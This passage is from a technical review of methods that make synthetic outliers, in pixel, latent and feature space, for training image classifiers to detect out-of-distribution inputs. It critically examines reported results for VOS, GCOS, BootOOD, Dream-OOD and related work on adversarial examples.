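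Their remedy, DROCC–LF, replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid. It uses a few known outliers to learn which coordinates affect the network's output, and measures distance mainly along those. On the noisy line, this gave a nearly correct boundary. They also tried it on handwritten zeros, with ones as the known outliers and zeros with half their pixels blanked out as a harder test. With the threshold set to accept 3% of the outliers, an ordinary classifier recognised 54% of the real zeros, while DROCC–LF recognised 99.4%. Most of this gain came from the basic search, since DROCC with the sphere and the same known outliers reached 98.2%.

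### Searching around noise images

Hein and colleagues also search for inputs that the network wrongly accepts, but they start far from the data. They make noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing each pixel at random, then blur the result and restore its contrast. From each noise image, the search takes 40 steps towards higher classifier confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 in total on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the classifier's confidence on the resulting image. Noise images make up half of each training batch.

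They call this adversarial confidence enhanced training and compare it with training on the same kind of noise without the search. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Searched noise" means noise images that a stronger, 200-step search altered to raise the classifier's confidence.

| Training data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Noise without search | Noise with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
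| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 94.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Searched noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |

The house-number classifier improved on every set of photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved greatly on house numbers but not at all on other photographs of objects and scenes. Hein and colleagues say that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles the training data. House numbers consist mostly of smooth areas of colour, so they may simply look more like blurred noise than the other photographs do.

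The search made little difference to the CIFAR-10 classifier's results on real images. On house numbers, training on noise without a search produced nearly all of the gain. The search made a large difference only against noise found by such a search, where training on plain noise left the classifier far worse than chance. Whether the search is worth doing therefore depends on whether the test outliers come from an adversary.

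Training with the search also makes the classifier less likely to become confident again far from the data, as the ReLU theorem predicts it will in an unbounded input space. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the permitted range. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images, while the one trained with the search was that confident on 3.4%. For house numbers, training with the search lowered the share of such images only to 50.2%.

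### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Research on adversarial examples separates on-manifold and off-manifold moves more cleanly, because the attacker can restrict the search to one kind. But the altered image keeps its original class label, so these experiments study the decision boundary between classes.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, began with a data set whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Once the letter and typeface are fixed, six numbers determine the image. For handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST and photographs of faces, they trained a separate generator on each class to approximate its manifold.

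The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The on-manifold attack changed the numbers that the generator turns into an image, so the result was still a plausible example of the class. Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and ran both attacks on each classifier.

The ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost perpendicularly. On the typeface data, the closest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image. But only six of the 784 directions are tangent to the manifold, so a random change would also be almost perpendicular, and this result is not evidence that attacks tend towards the normal directions.

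As Stutz and colleagues added training data, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while the success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed. Against fully connected networks, the ordinary attack's success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error. Training on more images from the manifold evidently does little to constrain the network off it. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning plausible images that the classifier would get right if it had been trained on enough similar ones.

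Training on the two kinds of adversarial example also had different effects. On-manifold examples improved accuracy on the typeface data, especially when there were few training images, but the benefit shrank on handwriting and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of normal training. When Stutz and colleagues combined the two kinds, accuracy rose but robustness to ordinary attacks fell. So for class labels, one kind of training point does not substitute for the other.

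On-manifold training also depends on knowing where each class ends. When a single generator covered all the classes, some moves along the manifold turned one letter into another. Training on those images with their original labels slightly reduced accuracy.

### Dimples in the decision boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation of why such small off-manifold moves change the label. They picture the data manifold as a horizontal sheet with cats and dogs scattered across it. They argue that the decision boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than forming vertical walls between the two. A short vertical step is then enough to change the label from cat to dog.

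They divide training into a fast phase, in which the boundary moves close to the manifold, and a slower one, in which the dimples form. Small networks trained on a flat sheet in three dimensions developed such a boundary. The boundary for CIFAR-10 cannot be plotted, so they measured its average distance from the test images. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off, as the model predicts, although it was already small at the start.

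They also restricted attacks to tangent or normal directions, which they estimated with an autoencoder. The table gives the distance each attack needed, as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack. The last column is √(n/k), where n is the number of pixel values and k is the dimension of the autoencoder's code. Because the classifier is nearly linear for small changes, this is roughly the ratio to expect for on-manifold attacks if its most sensitive direction were random.

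| Data | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack | On-manifold attack, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An on-manifold attack has to move much farther, but on MNIST and ImageNet the gap is smaller than expected by chance. Only CIFAR-10 shows extra sensitivity to normal directions. The number of normal directions explains most of the difference, and a classifier without dimples would show this difference too.

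The estimated tangent directions are also doubtful. On average, the autoencoder's reconstruction of a CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 units from the original, whereas an unrestricted attack needed a change of 0.3. The tangents therefore come from a point about 26 times as far from the original image as the adversarial example is.

The cause of the sensitivity is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues think that training builds up steep gradients in the normal directions because steep gradients make it easier to fit the labels with shallow dimples. Later experiments by Melamed and colleagues, using smaller starting weights, suggest that the gradients may be partly left over from the start of training.

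Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer the best-known rival explanation. They attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. They trained a network only on adversarial images labelled with the wrong class, and it still classified many normal test images correctly. Shamir and colleagues reply that the altered images all lie across the original network's decision boundary, so a network that fits their wrong labels ends up with nearly the same boundary. They regard the two accounts as complementary, but the two differ on what adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it makes the network rely on different features, while in the dimple model it mainly deepens the dimples.

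### From class labels to outliers

These results apply only partly to outlier detection, because the two tasks can require opposite answers for the same image. Stutz and colleagues' ordinary attack can change a digit-sized image by up to 8.4 units, and adversarial training teaches the network to keep the original label. Vernekar and colleagues label images as outliers after changing them by at most 1 unit. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary away from the data in the normal directions, while training on off-manifold outliers moves it closer. To train a network for both tasks, someone must decide how far from the data it should stop accepting inputs.

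The on-manifold experiments don't match the outlier case either. An on-manifold adversarial example has to remain a plausible member of its class, so Stutz and colleagues kept each number in the learned codes between −2 and 2, where training codes are common. An on-manifold outlier has to lie beyond that region. Their finding that more data fixes on-manifold errors applies inside the in-distribution boundary, and adding data from there doesn't give the classifier examples of what to reject.

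*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) shows the conflict most clearly. Because balls of fixed radius fill little of the tube around the manifold, the paper replaces the ball around each training example with a Voronoi cell, which contains every point closer to that example than to any example of another class. The attack follows the gradient away from the example and checks after each step that the new point is still inside the cell. A single example can then constrain the classifier much farther from the manifold, and the method can in principle learn from as few examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier.

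This constraint is unsuitable for outlier detection because the cells together fill the whole space, so a classifier that gives the right label throughout every cell never rejects anything. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) cuts each cell off at a distance ε from its example, which would let a classifier reject points outside the cells, but it uses these smaller cells only to measure robustness. One could also add training outliers as another class. The data's cells would then end halfway between the data and the outliers, but only where there are outliers, so it would again matter how well the outliers cover the space.

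*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold part of a perturbation exploits quirks of the network under attack and fails against other networks. Its attack therefore suppresses that part, often just by resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels. These operations remove fine detail, which only roughly approximates projecting onto the manifold. If the argument is right, off-manifold outliers found with one network would be of limited use for training another. But Shamir and colleagues hold that adversarial perturbations are mostly off-manifold, and they list as their main unsolved problem why these perturbations so often work on other networks.

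*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that take an image far from the manifold while the classifier keeps its original label with high confidence. This is closer to outlier detection than the usual attacks are, and the paper calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps with large ones. Hein and colleagues have some evidence about the reverse. Although their classifiers trained only on searched noise, far from the data, they also became less confident on adversarial examples close to the data. The AUROC on these examples rose from 0.4% to 77.8% for house numbers, and from 3.4% to 51.2%, which is about chance, for CIFAR-10.

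## Synthetic outliers in a classifier's feature space

The methods so far make outliers in pixel space or in the latent space of a separate autoencoder. Outliers can also be made in the classifier's own feature space, which often has only a few hundred dimensions. The classifier's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It can take a feature vector that no image produced, so an outlier can be made with simple arithmetic and no generator.

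"Manifold" has a looser meaning here. Researchers apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the features of one class to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the class varies along each. They treat the first directions, which together carry most of the variance, say 90%, as tangent and the rest as normal. The class still varies a little in the normal directions, so the split depends on the chosen percentage. The split also changes during training, because every update to the network's weights moves the features.

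All feature-space outliers are limited in that the layers that compute the features never process them. If the network maps a lorry and a dog to the same features, no boundary in feature space can separate the two. Even a tight, closed boundary around the dog features may correspond to a large, open region of pixel space.

### Tail samples from class Gaussians

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced virtual outlier synthesis, mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and label it. A detector trained on street scenes may confidently label a moose as a pedestrian, and the method is meant to help it recognise such objects as unfamiliar.

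VOS models the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. It estimates these during training from a queue of 1,000 recent feature vectors per class. It then draws 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier.

Suppose the network has 128 features. If the Gaussian fits, a typical member of a class lies at a Mahalanobis distance of about √128 ≈ 11.3 from the class mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies at about 14. Only about one real example in 10,000 is that far out. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the synthetic outliers conflict with almost no real data. Vernekar and colleagues' ellipsoids, by comparison, left 5% of the training images outside.

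A VOS outlier is usually a mixture of the two kinds, but mostly on-manifold. It departs from the class mean in all 128 directions at once, though its shift in any single direction is ordinary for the class. The typical shift in each direction is proportional to the class's standard deviation there, so the directions that carry 90% of the variance receive about 90% of the squared shift.

### The energy score

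To score an input, VOS uses its energy,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

where fₖ is the score of class k. Energy is low when at least one class score is high. The scores (10, 0) and (2, −8) give the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and −2.

Du and colleagues treat energy as a stand-in for how sparse the data are around x. The connection is loose, because ordinary training doesn't fix the level of the scores. Adding the same number to every class score of an image leaves the training loss unchanged and shifts the energy by that number. VOS therefore trains the energy directly, with the loss

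E_out[−log σ(φ(E(v)))] + E_in[−log σ(−φ(E(x)))],

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), v is an outlier, and φ is a small network that turns the energy into an outlier score. The loss falls as φ becomes higher on outliers and lower on real data. VOS adds it, with a weight β, to the detector's usual loss.

A linear last layer limits which outliers an energy score can reject. When the class scores fₖ are linear in the features, the energy, −log Σ exp(fₖ), is a concave function of the features, so the region where it exceeds a threshold is convex. A detector that rejects two points for their high energy must also reject every point on the line segment between them. It therefore can't reject outliers on opposite sides of a class and still accept the middle.

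For example, a classifier with one feature x might have two classes centred at 5 and −5, with scores x and −x respectively. The energy is −0.7 at x = 0, −5 at the class centres and −7 at x = 7. A threshold on energy can reject points between the classes, but it accepts points beyond either class because their energy is even lower than that of the class itself. VOS can partly avoid this because φ can learn to reject energies that are too low as well as too high.

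A network with 128 features and ten classes has at least 118 independent directions in which a feature vector can move without changing any class score. Any function of the class scores, including the energy, is constant along these directions. The accepted region therefore extends along them without limit, like the column in the square-patch example, wherever the training outliers lie.

When Du and colleagues replaced their loss with an extra reject class for the outliers, the FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 65.3% on one benchmark and from 44.3% to 53.0% on another. They say the extra class makes classification harder. The same geometry may also explain the result, because the region where one linear score is highest is convex, so a reject class in the last layer cannot surround a cluster of features. Vernekar and colleagues put a whole network between their outliers and the reject class, so their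 reject region could bend around the data.

### What VOS gained

Du and colleagues trained object detectors on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of everyday object, and on a collection of driving images. They tested the detectors on unfamiliar objects from two large photograph collections, COCO and OpenImages. They also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on six collections of mostly far outliers. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent for networks with the same or similar architecture.

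| Training data | Test outliers | Energy, no training outliers | Boundary GAN | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 56.9 | 60.9 | 47.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 58.7 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| Driving scenes | COCO | 60.1 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| Driving scenes | OpenImages | 55.0 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | Average of six sets | 33.0 | 37.3 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet) | Average of six sets | 27.4 | 83.7 | 22.5 |

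VOS improved on plain energy in every row, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.84% to 94.68% on CIFAR-10. Its lead over the strongest competitor was sometimes much smaller. On driving scenes, CSI, a method based on self-supervised learning, reached 47.1% and 37.1%.

A more informative comparison of training outliers used PASCAL VOC. The AUROC on COCO objects was 83.7% with the energy score and no outliers, and 88.7% with VOS.

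| Training outliers | AUROC on COCO |
|---|---|
| Images from the boundary GAN | 83.7 |
| Pixel blends of two familiar objects | 61.2 to 64.0 |
| Familiar features with noise added | 66.7 to 68.0 |
| Boxes that the detector takes for background | 63.5 to 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |

Outliers made by adding noise to real features lowered performance by about 16 points compared with using no outliers, presumably because many of them still lie among the real features. Plain Gaussian noise, which ignores the shape of the data, gave nearly half of VOS's gain over no outliers. VOS beat Gaussian noise by 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across three runs, so modelling the class tails carefully helps, but not a great deal. The comparison with pixel-space outliers is harder to interpret, because Du and colleagues state that all variants used the same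 loss but also describe training the classifier to give equal class probabilities on the GAN images and the blended images.

### Outliers without a Gaussian

VOS models each class with one Gaussian, which has the same weakness here as in Vernekar and colleagues' method. Tao and colleagues' non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS, 2023) drops the Gaussian assumption. According to Karzanov and Detyniecki's *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), NPOS uses rejection sampling, which draws many candidates and keeps only those that pass a test. It needs no formula for the shape of a class, so its outliers can follow an irregular edge or fall in a gap inside a class.

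To get varied outliers, Li and Zhang (2025) generate them from the training data with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general sampling method that treats the current sample as a moving particle. Each step gives the particle a random push and follows its path for some distance, so successive samples can be far apart. A simple random walk takes small steps and may spend a long time in one part of the boundary.

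Rejection sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can both produce on-manifold and off-manifold outliers without having to separate tangent from normal directions. The proportions depend on where the features are sparse. Varied outliers improve coverage only if they also stay near the edge of the data.

### Moving out along low-variance directions

Karzanov and Detyniecki also object to the Gaussian model, but they replace it with a method that aims for off-manifold outliers. Their method, GCOS, starts at the mean of a class and moves along a direction in which the class hardly varies. It borrows the stopping rule from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets thresholds using held-out examples. The steps are:

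1. At the start of each pass through the training data, run a held-out calibration set through the network. For each class, calculate how far these examples lie from the class mean, and record the 95th and 99th percentiles, q₉₅ and q₉₉.
2. For each training batch, add the new features to a queue and apply PCA. The leading directions that together carry at least 90% of the variance count as the manifold, and the others as candidate directions for outliers.
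3. Starting at the class mean μ, search along a low-variance direction v for the step lengths at which the distance score reaches q₉₅ and q₉₉.
4. Pick a step length α at random between these two, pick a sign at random, and use μ + αv or μ − αv as the outlier.

The distance score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

S(z) = Σᵢ ((z − μ) · vᵢ)² / λᵢ,

where vᵢ are the principal directions and λᵢ the variances along them.

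For example, a class with three features could have mean (2, 1, 0) and variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 along the three axes. The first two axes account for 5/5.25, or 95%, of the variance, so the third is the only low-variance direction and v = (0, 0, 1). Moving a distance α from the mean along v gives a score of α²/0.25 = 4α².

If the features are Gaussian, q₉₅ is about 7.81 and q₉₉ about 11.34. The method finds the step length for each by repeated halving. For q₉₅, a step of 2 scores 16, which is too high, a step of 1 scores 4, which is too low, and a step of 1.5 scores 9, which is slightly too high. The search narrows to 1.40. The same procedure gives 1.68 for q₉₉. With α = 1.5 and a positive sign, the outlier is (2, 1, 1.5), which equals the mean on the first two features and is 3 standard deviations from it on the third.

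Karzanov and Detyniecki want outliers that are hard but still separable from the data. The shell between the two percentiles produces such outliers in the three-feature example, but its outliers are easier to spot in a large feature space. With 128 Gaussian features, q₉₅ is about 155 and q₉₉ about 168. A real example reaches such a score by being slightly unusual in many directions. GCOS creates an outlier by moving away from the mean in a single direction, so the outlier lies between 12.5 and 13.0 standard deviations from the mean in that direction. Real examples almost never exceed 4, so measuring that direction would be enough to spot the outlier.

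However, the GCOS detector doesn't measure that direction. It uses the energy score, which stays the same whenever the class scores do. An outlier can therefore be extreme in feature space and still have the same energy as the class mean. When training on such outliers helps, the improvement must come from the few directions that do affect the class scores, or from how the loss reshapes the real features.

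### The loss, and a reversed sign

The GCOS loss compares real features with outliers:

max(0, S_L(real) − S_L(outlier) + m).

S_L is a "strangeness" score, either the energy or the Mahalanobis distance. The loss is zero once an outlier's score exceeds a real example's by at least the margin m. The method sets m in each batch to the difference between the 95th percentile and the median of the real examples' scores.

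For the main results, Karzanov and Detyniecki use energy in the loss and Mahalanobis distance only to place the outliers. They don't use energy for placement because the halving search requires a score that always rises as a point moves away from the class mean, and energy sometimes doesn't. Because log Σ exp(fₖ) is convex, at least one of the opposite outliers μ + αv and μ − αv has an energy no higher than that of μ, so the energy version of the loss can never be satisfied for both.

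The formula for the energy version also lacks a minus sign. As printed, S_L is log Σ wₖ exp(fₖ), which is high for familiar inputs, so the loss would train the network to score outliers as more familiar than the data. The pseudocode has the same form. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but one set of results raises the possibility of a similar slip in the code. In an experimental version of the detector that turns the scores into p-values, the energy-trained network had an AUROC of 2.4% on dog breeds, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong order.

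### Four datasets

Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that near outliers matter most, and they built four tests that use them. In Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the outliers are digits in the wrong colours. The Stanford Dogs classifier is trained on ten breeds and has to reject five others, such as the Labrador. In MVTec, the training images show undamaged industrial parts, and the outliers show defective ones. The retinopathy classifier grades one eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the outliers show other diseases.

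The table gives the AUROC in per cent, and all the detectors use the energy score. "GCOS outliers, VOS loss", which comes from an appendix, keeps VOS's loss and changes only the outliers. The last column, also from an appendix, gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Test | No outliers | VOS | GCOS outliers, VOS loss | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
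| Colored MNIST | 85.6 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 99.5 | 92.9 ± 3.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 97.4 ± 2.1 |
| MVTec | 94.9 | 80.4 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |
| Retinopathy | 69.7 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 76.6 ± 0.6 |
| Average | 84.6 | 86.2 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

In the main results, GCOS did better than VOS and the network trained without outliers on every dataset. On MVTec, training on VOS's outliers was much worse than training on none. Dream-OOD and NCIS, two methods that train on images from diffusion models, averaged 85.8% and 92.0%. On MVTec, NCIS scored 96.5%, which was better than GCOS.

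The repeated runs weaken this conclusion. On Colored MNIST and Stanford Dogs, the five-run mean for GCOS is below the single reported figure for VOS. On MVTec, the five-run mean is more than ten standard deviations above the main result, so the two figures are very unlikely to come from the same set-up. Karzanov and Detyniecki present the repeated runs as proof that their results don't depend on a lucky start, but don't explain this difference. They give no repeated runs for the other methods in the four-dataset comparison, so VOS's poor result on MVTec could come from one bad run.

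The column with VOS's loss is the fairest test of the outliers. Replacing tail samples with low-variance ones added about 10 points on retinopathy and 13 on MVTec, and made little difference on the other two. The MVTec classifier still did slightly worse than one trained without outliers. The larger improvement on MVTec also needed the new loss, and the version with Mahalanobis distance in the loss did even better, at 97.6%.

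### How many test outliers there were

The paper lists 856 outliers for Stanford Dogs and 635 for MVTec, but the scores in its table suggest far fewer. On Stanford Dogs, the FPR95 was 80% without outliers, 5% with VOS and 0% with GCOS. On MVTec, it was 27.69%, 70.77% and 23.08%, respectively, which match 18, 46 and 15 out of 65.

The paper's figures for the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) support this. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of test examples in the positive class. On Stanford Dogs, two of the p-value detectors have an AUROC of exactly 50%, the score for random guessing, and an AUPR of 83.33%, or five sixths. If the familiar images are the positive class, there were five of them for every outlier, so the test's 100 familiar images were paired with 20 outliers. The difference between VOS's 5% and GCOS's 0% would then be one image.

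On MVTec, training with GCOS and training without outliers differ by 3 defective parts out of 65, which is too small to count as an improvement. The drop to VOS's result is too large to be explained by chance in which parts were tested.

The AUPR values also show that Karzanov and Detyniecki tested several other baselines differently. On Stanford Dogs, detectors based on the top softmax probability or the highest class score have an AUPR of about 14%, while GradNorm, which uses gradients, has 91%, although their AUROCs are all between 56% and 59%. With 100 familiar images and all 856 outliers, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 10% if the familiar images are the positive class and about 90% if the outliers are. So these baselines were tested on the full set of outliers, with outliers as the positive class for GradNorm and familiar images as the positive class for the others.

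AUROC depends on neither choice, but the AUROCs of those baselines are hard to reconcile. The highest class score and the energy are nearly the same detector, because with seven classes the energy always lies within log 7, or about 1.9, of minus the highest score. Yet on MVTec, energy without training outliers has an AUROC of 94.9% and the highest class score has 55.3%, so the two results probably came from different networks. GCOS's large lead over these simple detectors is therefore not good evidence that its outliers help.

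### Ablations and older benchmarks

Karzanov and Detyniecki tried making a separate outlier along each low-variance direction, and also tried averaging the directions and moving along the average. With averaging, results improved steadily as they included more directions, and they conclude that averaging more varied directions gives more informative outliers. But the average isn't well defined, because PCA determines each direction only up to its sign. With 100 directions, reversing some of them gives a completely different average, so the direction the method uses depends on the arbitrary signs in the software's output.

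The number of outliers per class had no clear effect. This fits the earlier estimate that no practical number of outliers could cover a boundary with so many normal directions.

Results were best when the manifold directions carried 90% of the variance and worsened as this share approached 100%. Karzanov and Detyniecki think a higher share leaves too few directions for outliers. The classes are also small. Stanford Dogs has about 139 training images per breed, and PCA on 139 feature vectors can find at most 138 directions with any variance. If the feature space has more dimensions, the remaining directions show no variance only because the sample is small. A method that chooses the directions with the least variance may therefore be choosing those the sample gives the least information about.

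On the older benchmarks, GCOS's advantage over VOS disappears. For CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on four outlier collections, GCOS and Gaussian outliers with VOS's loss had the same average AUROC, 90.8%, but GCOS had the higher FPR95, 43.3% against 36.0%. GCOS was most clearly worse on the nearest of the four collections, the small photographs of CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was 82.5% against 87.1% for Gaussian outliers, although Karzanov and Detyniecki regard these benchmarks as mostly far outliers. In object detection with PASCAL VOC as training data, GCOS had a worse FPR95 than VOS on both COCO (51.3%) and OpenImages (60.7%), but a slightly better AUROC on OpenImages.

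### Between the classes or on their far sides

Karzanov and Detyniecki attribute the difference from VOS to where the outliers fall. Tail samples surround a class, so some of them land between two classes and interfere with the decision boundary. In a two-dimensional plot of the learned features, the GCOS outliers gather on the far sides of neighbouring classes. On this account, they teach the network that a class has a limit without disturbing the boundary between it and its neighbour.

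The first half of this explanation is plausible. Outliers between classes compete with the ordinary class labels, and blends of two familiar objects were the worst outliers in the VOS comparison.

But the algorithm chooses the sign of each step at random. If a low-variance direction leads away from the neighbouring class, the algorithm is equally likely to step away from that class or towards it. If the direction is perpendicular to the line between the classes, neither step leads to the far side. The pattern in the plot may partly come from the plotting method, UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances and directions.

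The energy score is also badly suited to rejecting outliers on the far side of a class, away from the other classes. In the example with one feature, the energy kept falling as x moved past the class centre at 5. A detector that rejects high energies accepts everything past the centre, whatever outliers it trains on, unless the network changes its features. An experiment could settle the matter by training only on outliers that point away from the nearest other class, then only on those that point towards it, and comparing the results.

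### Measuring the distance from the manifold directly

A detector can also measure how far a feature vector is from the manifold without training on outliers. ViM (virtual-logit matching, 2022) uses PCA to find the main directions of variation in the training features, then combines the size of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them with the class scores. An input can then count as unfamiliar even if its class scores are high.

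The remainder includes movement in directions that don't affect the class scores, which an energy score can't detect. But like the reconstruction error that Denouden and colleagues used, the remainder misses outliers that lie far along the manifold, so only the class scores can reveal those.

ViM gives reason to question whether a classifier needs off-manifold training outliers at all. As one of Karzanov and Detyniecki's baselines, it had an AUROC of 96.5% on Colored MNIST and 77.1% on retinopathy, both higher than VOS's, but only 60.8% on MVTec and 40.5% on Stanford Dogs. Its AUPR values follow the same pattern as GradNorm's, so its comparison with GCOS has the same flaws.

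### Outliers between class means

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, argue that near outliers, such as an unseen species of bird, tend to fall between the known classes in feature space. They therefore place synthetic outliers where Karzanov and Detyniecki want to avoid having them.

The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means spread out at equal distances from a common centre and at equal angles to one another. Each class then has hardly any manifold of its own, and the remaining structure is the arrangement of the means, which spans C − 1 dimensions for C classes.

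BootOOD first trains a classifier normally until it approaches this state. It then picks two real feature vectors from different classes and mixes them:

h_out = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ,

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Relative to the arrangement of class means, these are on-manifold outliers in the gaps between classes. None of them can lie outside the region that the classes enclose, so they provide no examples on the far sides.

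Mixed features are naturally closer to the centre than real ones. With ten fully collapsed classes at a distance r from the centre, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/9. The point halfway between two means is therefore at a distance of

r · √((1 − 1/9)/2) = 0.67r.

Wang and colleagues strengthen this difference during training. They add a small extra output, the radius head, and train it to sort the mixed features into several target distances, all below r. A further term pulls the distances towards those targets, and another penalises mixed features that point in the same direction as any class. They designed these terms not to directly change the layer that assigns class labels, which should limit the conflict with the class decision boundary that Karzanov and Detyniecki blame for VOS's failures.

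After training, BootOOD discards the radius head and uses standard scores, such as the top softmax probability or the length of the feature vector. The placement of the outliers near the common centre suits these scores. A linear last layer can reject the region near the centre because one convex set can cover it without including the classes around it.

Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, BootOOD did better than earlier methods that train without real outliers, especially on near outliers, and kept or improved classification accuracy. Their explanation for the gain conflicts with the one for GCOS, since one method benefits from outliers between classes and the other supposedly benefits from avoiding them. The methods also use different losses and train different parts of the network on the outliers, so the placement of the outliers may not be the deciding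 factor for either method.

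## Outlier images made with diffusion models

Unlike feature-space outliers, outlier images pass through every layer of the classifier, but training a generator to produce good ones is hard, as the boundary GAN showed. Several methods since 2023 avoid this training by using Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image generator already trained on billions of captioned images. They search only for inputs that make it produce useful outliers.

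### From an embedding to an image

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. Each training step mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a lies between 1 (no noise) and 0 (nothing but noise). The network receives x_t, the noise level and a description of the image, and training minimises the squared error of its prediction of ε. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over about 50 steps.

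Stable Diffusion generates an image from a description, normally a text prompt such as "a high-quality photo of a leopard". It looks up a token embedding, a list of 768 numbers, for each word or part of a word. One can replace the numbers for "leopard" with any other 768 numbers, including ones that match no word. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dream the Impossible* because nobody can list in words everything a classifier might fail to recognise.

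The output looks realistic because the model is trained to minimize squared error. The prediction that does this is an average, so removing the predicted noise gives the average of all the training images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced it. If the training data lie in the plane z = 0 of the square-patch example, every such average also has z = 0, so denoising returns a point to the plane from any height. On a curved manifold, an average of very different images is a blur that lies off the manifold, but this happens mainly in the early steps. By the last steps, little noise is left, so the average covers only images that are nearly alike.

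A diffusion model trained only on the patch would return points in the patch, which are useless as outliers. Stable Diffusion was trained on images that cover far more of the plane than any one classifier's data, and the embedding determines roughly where in the plane the generated image lands. If the embedding is unlike any it was trained on, the image may not look natural. Du and colleagues say only that their images "may be more on the natural image manifolds".

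### On one manifold and off another

Whether these outliers are on-manifold depends on which manifold is meant. Suppose the plane z = 0 represents all natural images, and leopard images lie along the x-axis, with those in the training set filling the stretch from (−1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0). A leopard in a more extreme pose than any in the training set might be at (1.1, 0, 0), which is on both the leopard manifold and the natural-image manifold. A leopard-print boot might be at (0.3, 0.2, 0), which is off the leopard manifold but on the natural-image manifold. A leopard image with faint speckle, the kind of off-manifold outlier that Vernekar and colleagues made from digits, might be at (0.3, 0, 0.1), which is off both manifolds.

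Most outliers made with diffusion models are realistic pictures of something outside the training classes, such as a boot, and some are unusual members of a class, such as an odd-looking leopard. They can vary in many directions, but only those that lead to other plausible pictures, which are few compared with the thousands of directions in pixel space. A classifier trained on them therefore sees almost no off-manifold outliers such as speckle. The usual benchmarks can't reveal this gap because their test outliers are real photographs, which also lie on the manifold of natural images.

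### Dream-OOD

Du and colleagues call their method Dream-OOD. It works as follows:

1. Train an image encoder so that each training image's embedding, scaled to length 1, points in nearly the same direction as the token embedding of its class name. Images and words then share one space.
2. For each training embedding, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance suggests that the embedding is at the edge of the data.
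3. Around each of these edge embeddings, draw several points from a Gaussian and keep the one farthest from the training data by the same measure.
4. Rescale that point to the length of the class name's embedding, put it in the prompt in place of the class name, and generate an image.

The method generates 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 for a data set with 100 classes. The classifier then trains on the real and generated images with the energy loss from VOS.

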